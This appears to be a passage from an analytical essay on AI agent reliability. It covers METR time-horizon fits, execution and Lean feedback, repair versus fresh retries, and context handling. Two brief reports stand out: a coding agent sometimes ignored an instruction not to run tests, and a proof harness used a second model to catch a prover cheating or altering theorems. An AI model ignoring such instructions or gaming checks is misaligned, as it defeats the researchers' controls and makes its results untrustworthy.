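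Ord's curve has one adjustable parameter and the logistic curve has two, yet they fitted METR's data roughly equally well. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But he judged the fit by eye and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

Success rates for the people who did METR's tasks fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the graph might simply combine people of different abilities.

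### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton (2026) made the comparison in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ).

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with task length, as it does for a part that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was 0.37.

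The differences are large away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives:

| k | Success at 1 hour | Success at 20 hours | Success at 100 hours | Length at which success is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 41% | 20% | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k therefore raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The bottom right figure of 0.4 seconds can't be taken literally, because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, and few useful tasks take a person so little time.

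Ord changed his mind in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the Weibull curve's k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the curve has an extra adjustable number. He put the typical k at about 0.6 and noted that it had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower at every length, not because it fell more steeply.

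Individual estimates are noisy, though. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is about 11, but it would be 3 under a constant hazard rate and 7 with a k of 0.6. Ord expected this model's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it was similar to that of the other models.

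Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic curve, with each fitting better for seven models. This doesn't support a constant hazard rate, because the logistic curve's hazard rate also falls on long tasks. If the logistic curve is as steep at 10 hours as the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, it gives a success rate of 13% at 100 hours, compared with 6% for the Weibull curve. The choice of curve matters more for reliable work on short tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and the data can't show which is right.

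Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks fall at a similar pace. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length would cut 46% to 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard rate would predict 5% for the longer tasks. Both months fit a k between 0.4 and 0.5, so the shape of the curve barely changed even though success rates rose a great deal. However, researchers may give agents long tasks mainly when those tasks look suitable.

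The horizon itself carries over less well from one set of tasks to another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to put the 80% horizon at 9 minutes for work inside Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks, 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours on METR's chart.

### Recovery, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

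Hamilton suggests that agents get better over time rather than accumulating errors, and that they succeed by overcoming problems along the way. Recovery could produce a falling hazard rate, as it does in Miranda's two-state model.

But METR's scores show only whether a run passed at the end, not when it went wrong. The hazard rate comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. A low k means that agents do better on ten-hour tasks than their results on one-hour tasks would suggest, but not that an agent is less likely to go wrong in the tenth hour of a task than in the first.

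The same pattern appears without any recovery if some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The hazard rate is constant within each kind, and no mistake is ever repaired. The agent completes half of all 2.6-hour tasks. At 26 hours, it fails almost all the hard tasks but completes 16% of the easy ones, so its overall success rate is 8%. A constant hazard rate across all tasks would give 0.1%, and a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 would give 6%. Someone who saw only the overall success rates could easily conclude that the agent was recovering from its mistakes.

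METR's tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have succeeded on only one task in 64. Whether GPT-5 completes a two-hour task therefore depends mostly on which task it gets, not on chance mistakes along the way. In OpenAI's figures, success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

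Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If some tasks labelled as ten hours really take three and others thirty, the success rate at ten hours is an average over all of them, which flattens the curve and lowers k. This could be a bigger problem in METR's new task set, where most times are estimates.

Length and difficulty are hard to separate even when the times are accurate. A task may take people a long time because it has many steps or because one step needs a rare insight, and only many steps give errors more chances to compound. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model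 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Using a single k for the whole range hides this difference, and the estimate of k may depend partly on which lengths a model was tested on.

The gap between people and models is even harder to interpret. An agent's six attempts at a task come from the same model, while the human results come from many people with different skills, which alone would lower the human k. The human times also come only from people who succeeded, so the task lengths used to plot human success depend partly on who succeeded. The human k of 0.37 therefore doesn't establish that people are better at recovering from mistakes, though they may well be.

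Ord's original inference had a weakness too, because success can fall exponentially even if agents repair most of their errors. This happens when the remaining errors go undetected or become fatal at a steady rate. The shape of the curve can rule out one constant error rate for all tasks, but it can't be used to work out how often agents repair their mistakes.

### Measuring recovery directly

METR's results are also weak evidence about the effect of feedback from the environment, because the agents always have tools. The chart has no result for Opus 4.6 writing code without being able to run it, for example. Both the model and the harness can change from one point on the chart to the next, since METR picks a harness that suits the model.

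Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models. If so, the growth in time horizons would support the case for loops grounded in feedback from the environment. But METR's data can't separate these causes, and Marcus doesn't test the claim.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough hint. It estimates that the model's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without first reasoning in writing. That is far below a working week, but the tasks were different, and the model had to work without written reasoning as well as without tools.

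METR's tasks may also make recovery look easier than it is elsewhere. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of the tasks are "punishing" and that all can be scored automatically. An agent that breaks a program in a test environment can usually try again, but a second attempt may not help if it has sent a customer the wrong refund.

A better experiment would vary the length of the task while keeping the difficulty of each step the same. Researchers could design programs with 5, 20 or 80 modules of one kind, each using the output of earlier ones, and shuffle the order so that hard modules don't cluster at the end. The same model would write each program in three conditions. In the first, it would be shown what its code did when it ran, and in the second, it would get the same number of calls but no results. In the third, it would be shown a model's prediction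 of what the code would do, to test whether any gain came from the real results or just from having more to read.

Tests hidden from the agent would run after every module and record when the program went wrong and whether the agent later repaired it. Researchers could use these records to measure the error rate and the recovery rate directly. All three groups would do the same tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard ones couldn't explain a difference between their curves. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test was similar but used chains of only one length.

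People who think feedback from the environment stops errors accumulating would expect the agent that gets real results to repair more of its errors than the agent that doesn't, and its lead to grow as the task lengthens from 5 modules to 80. If both agents repaired their errors equally often, the recovery would have to come from the model's own reasoning, as it did in the logic problems that Stav and colleagues used.

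## Coding and mathematics with and without execution feedback

Researchers have already run experiments similar to the one proposed above on single programs and single proofs. They give a model the same problems several times and change only the information it receives between attempts. They generally don't vary the length of the task, so the results show whether feedback helps a model correct its mistakes, but not whether the benefit grows as tasks get longer.

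Test results can help in three ways. They can inform the next attempt, as when the wrong answer for 1, 2, 3, 4 led the writer to fix its median function. A harness can use them to filter programs, generating many and keeping one that passes, even if no model reads the results. Developers can also use them to train a model by rewarding it for programs that pass.

Comparing an agent that revises its code with a model that gets one try confuses the benefit of execution feedback with the benefit of extra tries. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. In five independent attempts, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving the problem at least once. If it instead revises its code up to five times and succeeds 50% of the time, it does much better than with one try but worse than if it had started again each time.

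The 67% also depends on feedback, because a test has to identify the attempt that worked. Without one, picking one of the five programs at random brings the success rate back to 20%. So when fresh attempts beat repair, a plain pass or fail helped more than the details of the failure, and execution feedback was still useful.

### Small models that repair their own programs

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, every retry started afresh from the original request. In another, the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In a third, it saw the failed program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The last condition also told it to diagnose the failure in writing first. The table gives the percentage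 of problems solved:

| Model size | One attempt | Fresh retries | Failed program shown | Program and test result | Program, result and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

In every condition, the run ended as soon as a program passed the tests. For the smallest model, retrying from scratch and using the tests to filter the attempts added 18 points, but showing the model the failed program reduced that gain by a third. Showing the test result as well made no statistically significant difference at any model size.

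Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Better models lost less from seeing the failed program. A weak DeepSeek model's score fell by 14 points and the largest Qwen model's by only 2, so the problem may disappear in stronger models.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder cases, 290 model-problem pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. Four fresh attempts solved 26 of them, while four attempts that started from failed code solved only 8. Adding facts about what the failed code did when it ran raised that to 26. Generic remarks in the same layout raised it only to 11, which suggests that the facts themselves helped, although this difference reversed in a small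 separate sample. Attempts with this feedback solved no more cases than fresh attempts, so the feedback mostly undid the harm of showing the model its failed code.

These experiments revisit an older dispute over whether models do better by repairing failed programs or starting again. Self-Debugging and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, had models revise programs in response to test results or written criticism, and both reported gains. *ExecCritic* (2026) distinguishes such methods from others of the time, such as CodeT and LEVER, which used tests or execution results to choose among candidates. Olausson and colleagues then took into account the compute that repair uses. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that they found modest gains, which varied between models and problems and could be matched by fresh attempts. A fair test therefore has to compare repair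 with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. Counting attempts isn't enough, because a repair prompt also contains the failed code and the error messages, which the model has to process.

### Larger models and more specific feedback

Fresh attempts can also work better than repair with larger models. *InteractBench* (2026) uses competition problems in which a program must discover hidden information by interacting with a judge. The stronger models did better with five rounds of repair than with a single attempt, but worse than with five independent attempts. Repair removed many compilation errors and violations of the judge's protocol. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the model had not solved the underlying problem, and error messages seldom help a model find a new approach.

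Feedback does better when the comparison gives every condition a revision and changes only what the model learns. *FLARE* (2026) tested revisions with execution results, with a prediction of which line was faulty, and with both. With a single candidate, the scores were:

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Execution results only | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Predicted faulty line only | 50.9% | 50.4% |
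| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

The predicted line added nearly 5 points on both sets of problems, and execution results therefore added a further 4 points on one and 8 on the other. This fits the earlier calculation that finding a bug takes more bits than noticing one. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a type error, a failed assertion and a timeout each call for a different repair, whereas many environments outside coding report only that the task failed.

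*Trace2Eval* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of a second attempt in larger development tasks. Agents got a second pass at the same unfinished product, with either the original request repeated or comments on specific weaknesses. Repeating the request raised the average score in every configuration, and the comments raised it more. However, the comments came from a scoring rubric rather than from running the code, so the agent also learned what the scorers wanted.

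### Fixing bugs without running the code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work on whole code repositories, using 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in open-source projects. The study varied how often the agents could run tests or project code, but always let them search, read and edit files.

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 127 bugs without execution and 131 with unlimited execution. Codex, running on GPT-5.2, fixed 147 without and 148 with. An open agent running on the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed 20 either way. The two commercial agents combined had 21 cases where only the run with execution succeeded and 16 where only the run without it did, which is roughly what random variation between runs would produce.

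Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction not to run tests, so the researchers repeated half of its attempts with the commands blocked. With them blocked, it fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run anything. In most of the comparisons, the samples are too small to rule out a benefit from execution of several percentage points, but a large benefit is unlikely on these bugs. Without execution, Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time.

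These agents needed little feedback. Claude Code edited the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, and the commercial agents finished 54–66% of cases with a single edit, which leaves errors little chance to accumulate. When the commercial agents failed, their patches had usually passed the tests the agents chose to run, so the feedback gave them no reason to continue.

The models may also have seen the fixes during training, since the repositories are public. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. A model could still remember where a bug was and roughly how somebody fixed it.

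More feedback could even do harm. The Qwen agent did best with a budget of one test run, fixing 31 bugs instead of 20. With unlimited runs, test output filled its limited context, and it more often finished without producing a patch.

### Predicting results instead of running code

A model can also try to work out what its program would do, which was the third condition in the proposed experiment. This can be enough for simple programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes QualityFlow, a system that predicted test outcomes on basic Python problems with more than 98% precision and recall. Another system performed almost the same with a simulated tester as with a real compiler.

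It worked less well in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), in which Qwen3-32B and another open model, CWM, predicted the results of running their programs and revised the programs accordingly. Without special training, their scores were no better than with a single attempt, and often worse. The models predicted the outputs poorly and did not use the feedback.

Models that review their own answers without running them may also do slightly better when allowed to start over. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) had six models revise their answers to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems for up to 16 rounds without running the code. Encouraging them to write new drafts as well as revise old ones raised the average score by 0.6 points.

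### How Lean rejects a faulty step

Mathematics has a stricter verifier than a set of tests, which only tries a program on particular inputs. In the programming language Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking the proof means checking that the program has that type (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026, *Compile to Compress*). A proof that Lean accepts covers every case in the theorem.

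Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that n² ≥ n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It tries dividing both sides by n, which leaves n ≥ 1. The rule for dividing requires n > 0, so Lean adds that condition to the goals still to prove. The model can't prove it, because n might be 0, so Lean rejects the proof, which a human reader might well have accepted. The unproved goal shows the model what it missed, and it can repair the proof by handling 0 separately.

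Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple loop in which a model proposes a proof and Lean compiles it. If there are errors, the harness returns them to the model. If the proof compiles without errors, the harness checks it for added axioms and for "sorry", a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. A second model then checks that the first hasn't altered the theorem or otherwise cheated.

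Lean checks only the theorem as written, so a formal statement can compile and still misstate the original problem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studies such errors.

### Proving with and without Lean's messages

Li and Li ran the closest equivalent of the small-model coding experiments, using difficult competition problems. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean. After a failed proof, each model got four more attempts. The table gives the number of problems it solved at least once:

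| What the model saw | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the theorem and an instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |

Neither model did clearly better with any kind of feedback than with a fresh start. The main harm came from showing a model its own failed proof, which DeepSeek copied exactly in 61% of attempts. Showing a model a failed proof of a different theorem did not cause this harm.

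Showing Qwen Lean's message about its failed proof recovered most of its lost performance, while showing it a message from a different problem recovered much less. Most of this benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used obsolete Lean syntax. The message for the correct problem didn't help DeepSeek at all.

Li and Li also gave the models up to 64 attempts on a separate set of 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded in 45% of runs when it repaired proofs using Lean's messages and 63% when it started afresh, though with so few problems the gap could be chance. DeepSeek succeeded in 25% of runs with repair and 75% with fresh attempts. The repair prompts averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt, so repair fell further behind when the researchers limited total tokens. Repair did best when they counted only the tokens the models wrote, but even then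 Qwen's repairs only matched its fresh attempts.

Requena and colleagues found the opposite with a stronger model. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from PutnamBench, which is drawn from a hard undergraduate competition. The model rarely proved a theorem in a single attempt, and more independent attempts barely helped. Of their additions, letting the model revise its last proof using Lean's messages produced the largest improvement. It still tended to repeat old mistakes, but keeping notes on what it had learned reduced this problem. With notes, it proved 7% more theorems than when it was shown its last five attempts, at 20% lower cost.

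Some other reported gains are harder to interpret because the comparisons don't equalise the amount of computation. In *OProver* (2026), a prover with 8 billion parameters solved 31.9% of a set of undergraduate problems with Lean's messages and 22.4% without them. But the version without messages stopped after its first 32 proofs, while the version with messages could go on to revise its proofs. *CAM-Bench* (2026) likewise warns that its comparison between GPT-5.4 with Lean tools and models making 32 direct attempts doesn't equalise the number of tokens.

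### When repair beats starting again

Li, Tian and Wang give a condition that may reconcile these results. Let d be the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds and r the probability that an attempted repair does. After n fresh attempts, the probability of having a proof is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If only m of the attempts are fresh and the others are repairs, it is

1 − (1 − d)ᵐ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The second is larger whenever r is greater than d. For example, if d is 0.1% and r is 1%, 64 fresh attempts find a proof 6% of the time, while 5 fresh attempts and 59 repairs find one 45% of the time. If d is 30%, a few fresh attempts will almost certainly succeed, so repair can add little. The formula assumes that every failed proof is equally easy to repair, which is unlikely, but it explains why repair can do worse than fresh attempts on moderately hard problems and better on very hard ones.

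They also raised r by training Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on examples of its own failed proofs, Lean's messages and working corrections. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model proved 41 of 660 PutnamBench theorems by starting afresh each time. The trained model proved 104 when it chose at random between starting afresh and repairing an earlier failure. A version trained only on complete proofs proved 44, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

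Extra compute at run time does not explain the difference either. The original model and the repairing model each processed about 980 million tokens. The repairing model read nearly ten times as many tokens as the original but generated about half as many, and generating a token takes more compute than reading one.

Even so, individual repairs rarely worked on the hardest problems. The most common error was an unfinished goal, which Lean can identify precisely, but the trained model resolved it only 0.34% of the times it occurred. The highest resolution rate among the ten most common errors was 4%.

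### Keeping the parts that work

Comparisons on short problems may understate the value of feedback on long ones, because restarting takes little work when the whole job is one function. On a 500-step task with a 1% error rate per step, a harness that could only restart the whole task would need about 150 attempts on average, while one that checked each step perfectly would redo only about five steps.

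*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proofs. In its harness, a model first attempts a direct proof and revises it using Lean's messages. If that fails, the model proposes smaller results, called lemmas, and writes a sketch that proves the theorem if the lemmas are true. Lean checks the sketch, and a model judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. The harness then repeats this process for each lemma and stores the proved ones for reuse.

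Suppose a proof needs 12 lemmas, and the model has an even chance of proving each in one attempt. It would get all 12 right at once in only one of 4,096 attempts on average. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs about 24 attempts at single lemmas, because an accepted lemma stays correct however long the rest of the proof becomes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro proved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 128 independent attempts at each, but it proved all 12 when used in LEAP. On a separate set of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, its score rose from 20% to 83% on the basic half and from 3% to 57% on the advanced half.

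The comparison can't show how much of this came from Lean's messages, since LEAP also added planning, a search tool for existing theorems and many more model calls. The model that judges the lemmas matters too, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from some lemmas even if they are no easier to prove than the theorem itself.

### Training models on execution feedback

The third use of feedback is to train the model itself rather than add to its context. In RLEF, Gehring and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write and revise code over several rounds, with rewards based on the results of running the code. *MURPHY* (2025) builds on this approach but changes how failed attempts earn credit.

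In MURPHY, a model writes eight programs for each problem, and the harness runs them. Each failed program goes back to the model with its test results, and the model writes up to eight revisions. A failed program then receives the score of its best revision if that is higher than its own. Training therefore rewards first attempts that lead to a working program, even if they don't work themselves.

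On LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty, this training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the first attempt from 45.3% to 51.1%, and its score after five rounds from 61.7% to 67.6%. The model gained about 16 points from revising with or without this training, so nearly all the improvement came from better first programs. Other results suggest better use of feedback. On a set of basic Python problems, training gave the smaller Qwen3-1.7B a lead of only 1 point on the first attempt but 8 points after three rounds. These scores compare one revising model with another, so they don't show whether either would have done better with fresh attempts instead of revisions.

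Training can also reduce the need for feedback at run time. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to review and correct its own code. The trained model's scores rose further when it reviewed its work in a closed chain, without seeing the code run.

In Lean, a program can automatically produce examples of mistakes for this kind of training, although Razied doubted that anyone would ever assemble enough of them. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) systematically breaks correct proofs and trains models to repair them using the resulting compiler messages.

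### Checked manuscripts and rebuilt games

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, a blog about the proof checker Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would reject a proof that depended on a step with the wrong sign, but it might not catch a wrong sign in the theorem itself, because the altered theorem could also be true. Readers still have to find these errors in the roughly 400 manuscripts without such code.

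Hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can compare the result with the original.

An agent can compile its version of a function and compare the machine code with the game's to find any remaining differences. Once a function matches, the agent can leave it alone and move on to the next, as with LEAP's lemmas. New software has no original to compare with, so somebody has to decide what it should do and write the tests.

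## Whether agents act on the feedback they receive

An agent can receive accurate feedback and still repeat its mistake. When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and ask the model to continue. The message might help the model choose a better call, but the model might also copy the failed one. The small models in the coding and proof experiments often copied failed work they could see.

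### Copying a failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured both effects in six open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models called tools in a simulated office to look up contacts, write files and manage a calendar. Gumaan took correct calls and gave each an error that small models often make, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date. The test compared how likely a model was to write the faulty call before and after the harness added the call and its error message to the context.

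For a faulty call a, an earlier context C and an error message o, the measure is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability that the model gives to writing the call. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the call less likely, as the designers of harnesses intend. It was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 in natural logarithms. That is about −1 per token, so each token of the faulty call became roughly 2.8 times as likely.

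The correct call shares most of its text with the faulty one, so it became more likely too, but by much less. Gumaan therefore also compared the faulty call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the probability of the faulty call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. A model that always chose the most likely token would have repeated the faulty call word for word in 19% of cases, up from none. Nearly all of those cases came from one family of models, SmolLM2.

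To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. That splits the change into two parts:

copying = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)  
meaning = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n).

The copying part and the meaning part add up to −G. The copying part is the effect of having the faulty call in the context at all, and the meaning part is the effect of learning that it failed. For the largest model, copying added 11.7 to the log-probability of the faulty call. Learning that the call had failed should have lowered the log-probability but raised it by another 2.2, possibly because the error message repeated the tool name and argument. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the error message with a false report of success changed the log-probability by less than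 1 in five of the six models.

Gumaan repeated the test on Python programs, using the interpreter's real error messages. The messages did push the three models tested away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was typically about 61 times as large.

Adding a hint about the correct argument did not measurably change the chance that an agent would repeat a failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Removing the call's text and leaving only a short description of the failure eliminated 76% of the effect.

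### When the mistake is the model's own

The faulty calls in that test were planted, and the models would rarely have written them on their own, since the starting probability was 0.06. A mistake that a model makes on its own was already likely, so copying can't raise its probability as much.

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own calls on 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each. It always took the most likely token. The harness handled failed calls in six ways:

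| After a failed call, the harness | Tasks completed | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both and prohibited repeats in the instructions | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the call and the error message | 33% | 80% |
| Kept both and blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
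| Used a description and blocked exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition. The first failure on a task can't be a repeat, so a model that makes the same failed call five times has a repeat rate of 80%. After a deletion, the model did almost nothing but repeat the failed call. The paper's title obscures that keeping the standard record of a failure helped a great deal compared with deleting it. The record made the model's own mistakes less likely to recur, although it made planted mistakes more likely.

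Fewer repeats did not necessarily mean more completed tasks. In one task, the model had to save a converted distance to a file. It wrote the number in a form that the tool couldn't parse, then made the identical call four more times. When the harness blocked exact repeats, the model kept the faulty argument and added another containing fragments of the error message. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of completed tasks, but Gumaan could not explain why, and 24 tasks are too few to settle it.

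### Success rates after a failed attempt

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, looks at whole attempts instead of single calls. In Yang's model, an attempt has T steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt. After a failure, the remains of the failed attempt stay in the context and raise that probability to ε₁. The chances that a first and a later attempt succeed are then

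p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ,

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

Yang applies this to a commercial coding agent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent solved 76.1% of 500 human-checked SWE-bench problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% only if p₁ is 11.3%. If each attempt has eight steps, as Yang assumes, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, or 7.1-fold.

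The close fit is no evidence for the model, because Yang chose one number, p₁, to match one observation. The assumed number of steps matters little (50 steps would give a ratio of 7.8). More importantly, the same results could arise because some problems are harder than others. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of them and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination.

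Yang's other data suggest that problem difficulty matters a lot. Two agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five attempts at each problem and started afresh every time, so no failed attempt could affect the next. USEagent solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% predicted for independent attempts. OpenHands solved 44.1% within five, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Both gaps are about twice as large as Verdent's, and Yang attributes them to difficulty. Verdent describes its retries only as consecutive attempts on the same issue, without specifying whether the failed ones stayed in the context. The 7.1-fold increase therefore doesn't measure contamination, although contamination may well have occurred.

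### Whether to clear the context

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and proves that this always helps in a model where a failed attempt raises the error rate of the next one and contributes nothing useful. Yang also calculates that clearing the context would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more problems, but this assumes that fresh attempts are independent, which the results for USEagent and OpenHands contradict.

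Gumaan objects that deleting the failure restores the context that produced it. A model that always takes the most likely token will then produce the same call. If the agent repeats a whole attempt this way and the environment behaves identically, the second attempt fails as the first did, and Verdent's success rate would stay at 76.1% no matter how many attempts the agent made.

The two positions conflict less if the model samples its output at random, as many agents do. A fresh start can then produce a different attempt, and Gumaan agrees that the result for deletion applies only to models that don't sample. In Verma's coding experiment, small models rewrote nearly the same program far less often when they started afresh than when they could see the failed one. Variation can also come from the environment. Gumaan cites a 2026 experiment by Zenkri and Brock in which an agent did up to 2.85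 times as well on a mechanical puzzle when the researchers degraded its observations, because it got stuck in fewer loops.

A harness can also keep the diagnosis and remove the failed work. In Li and Li's proof experiment, DeepSeek's prover did much better with Lean's error message alone than with both the message and its failed proof, though a fresh start was slightly better still. Removing the failed work can make the message harder to understand. For example, an error about a specific value may make little sense without that value.

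Clearing an agent's context doesn't undo its actions. Deleting a failed proof has no outside effects, but an agent that refunds a customer and then loses the record may issue the refund again. An agent that acts on the world therefore needs a record of its actions, even when a fresh context would help it reason.

### Frontier models

The models in Gumaan's study are far smaller than those that run most serious agents. Within each family, the copying problem was milder in larger models. In SmolLM2, for example, the effect per token fell from 1.21 in the smallest model to 0.71 in the largest. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan rightly doesn't treat it as a forecast. Size alone might not solve the problem, since self-conditioning was no weaker in larger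 models and disappeared only in those trained to reason.

Stronger models still repeat themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in Requena and colleagues' proof experiment, though less when it kept notes. Verdent, whose agent ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, reports that coding agents can fall into repetitive loops when a bug description is vague.

More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by seeing what its moves do, so it can hardly progress without using feedback. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human number of moves divided by the agent's, then squared, up to a maximum of 100%. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%.

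In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the context exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

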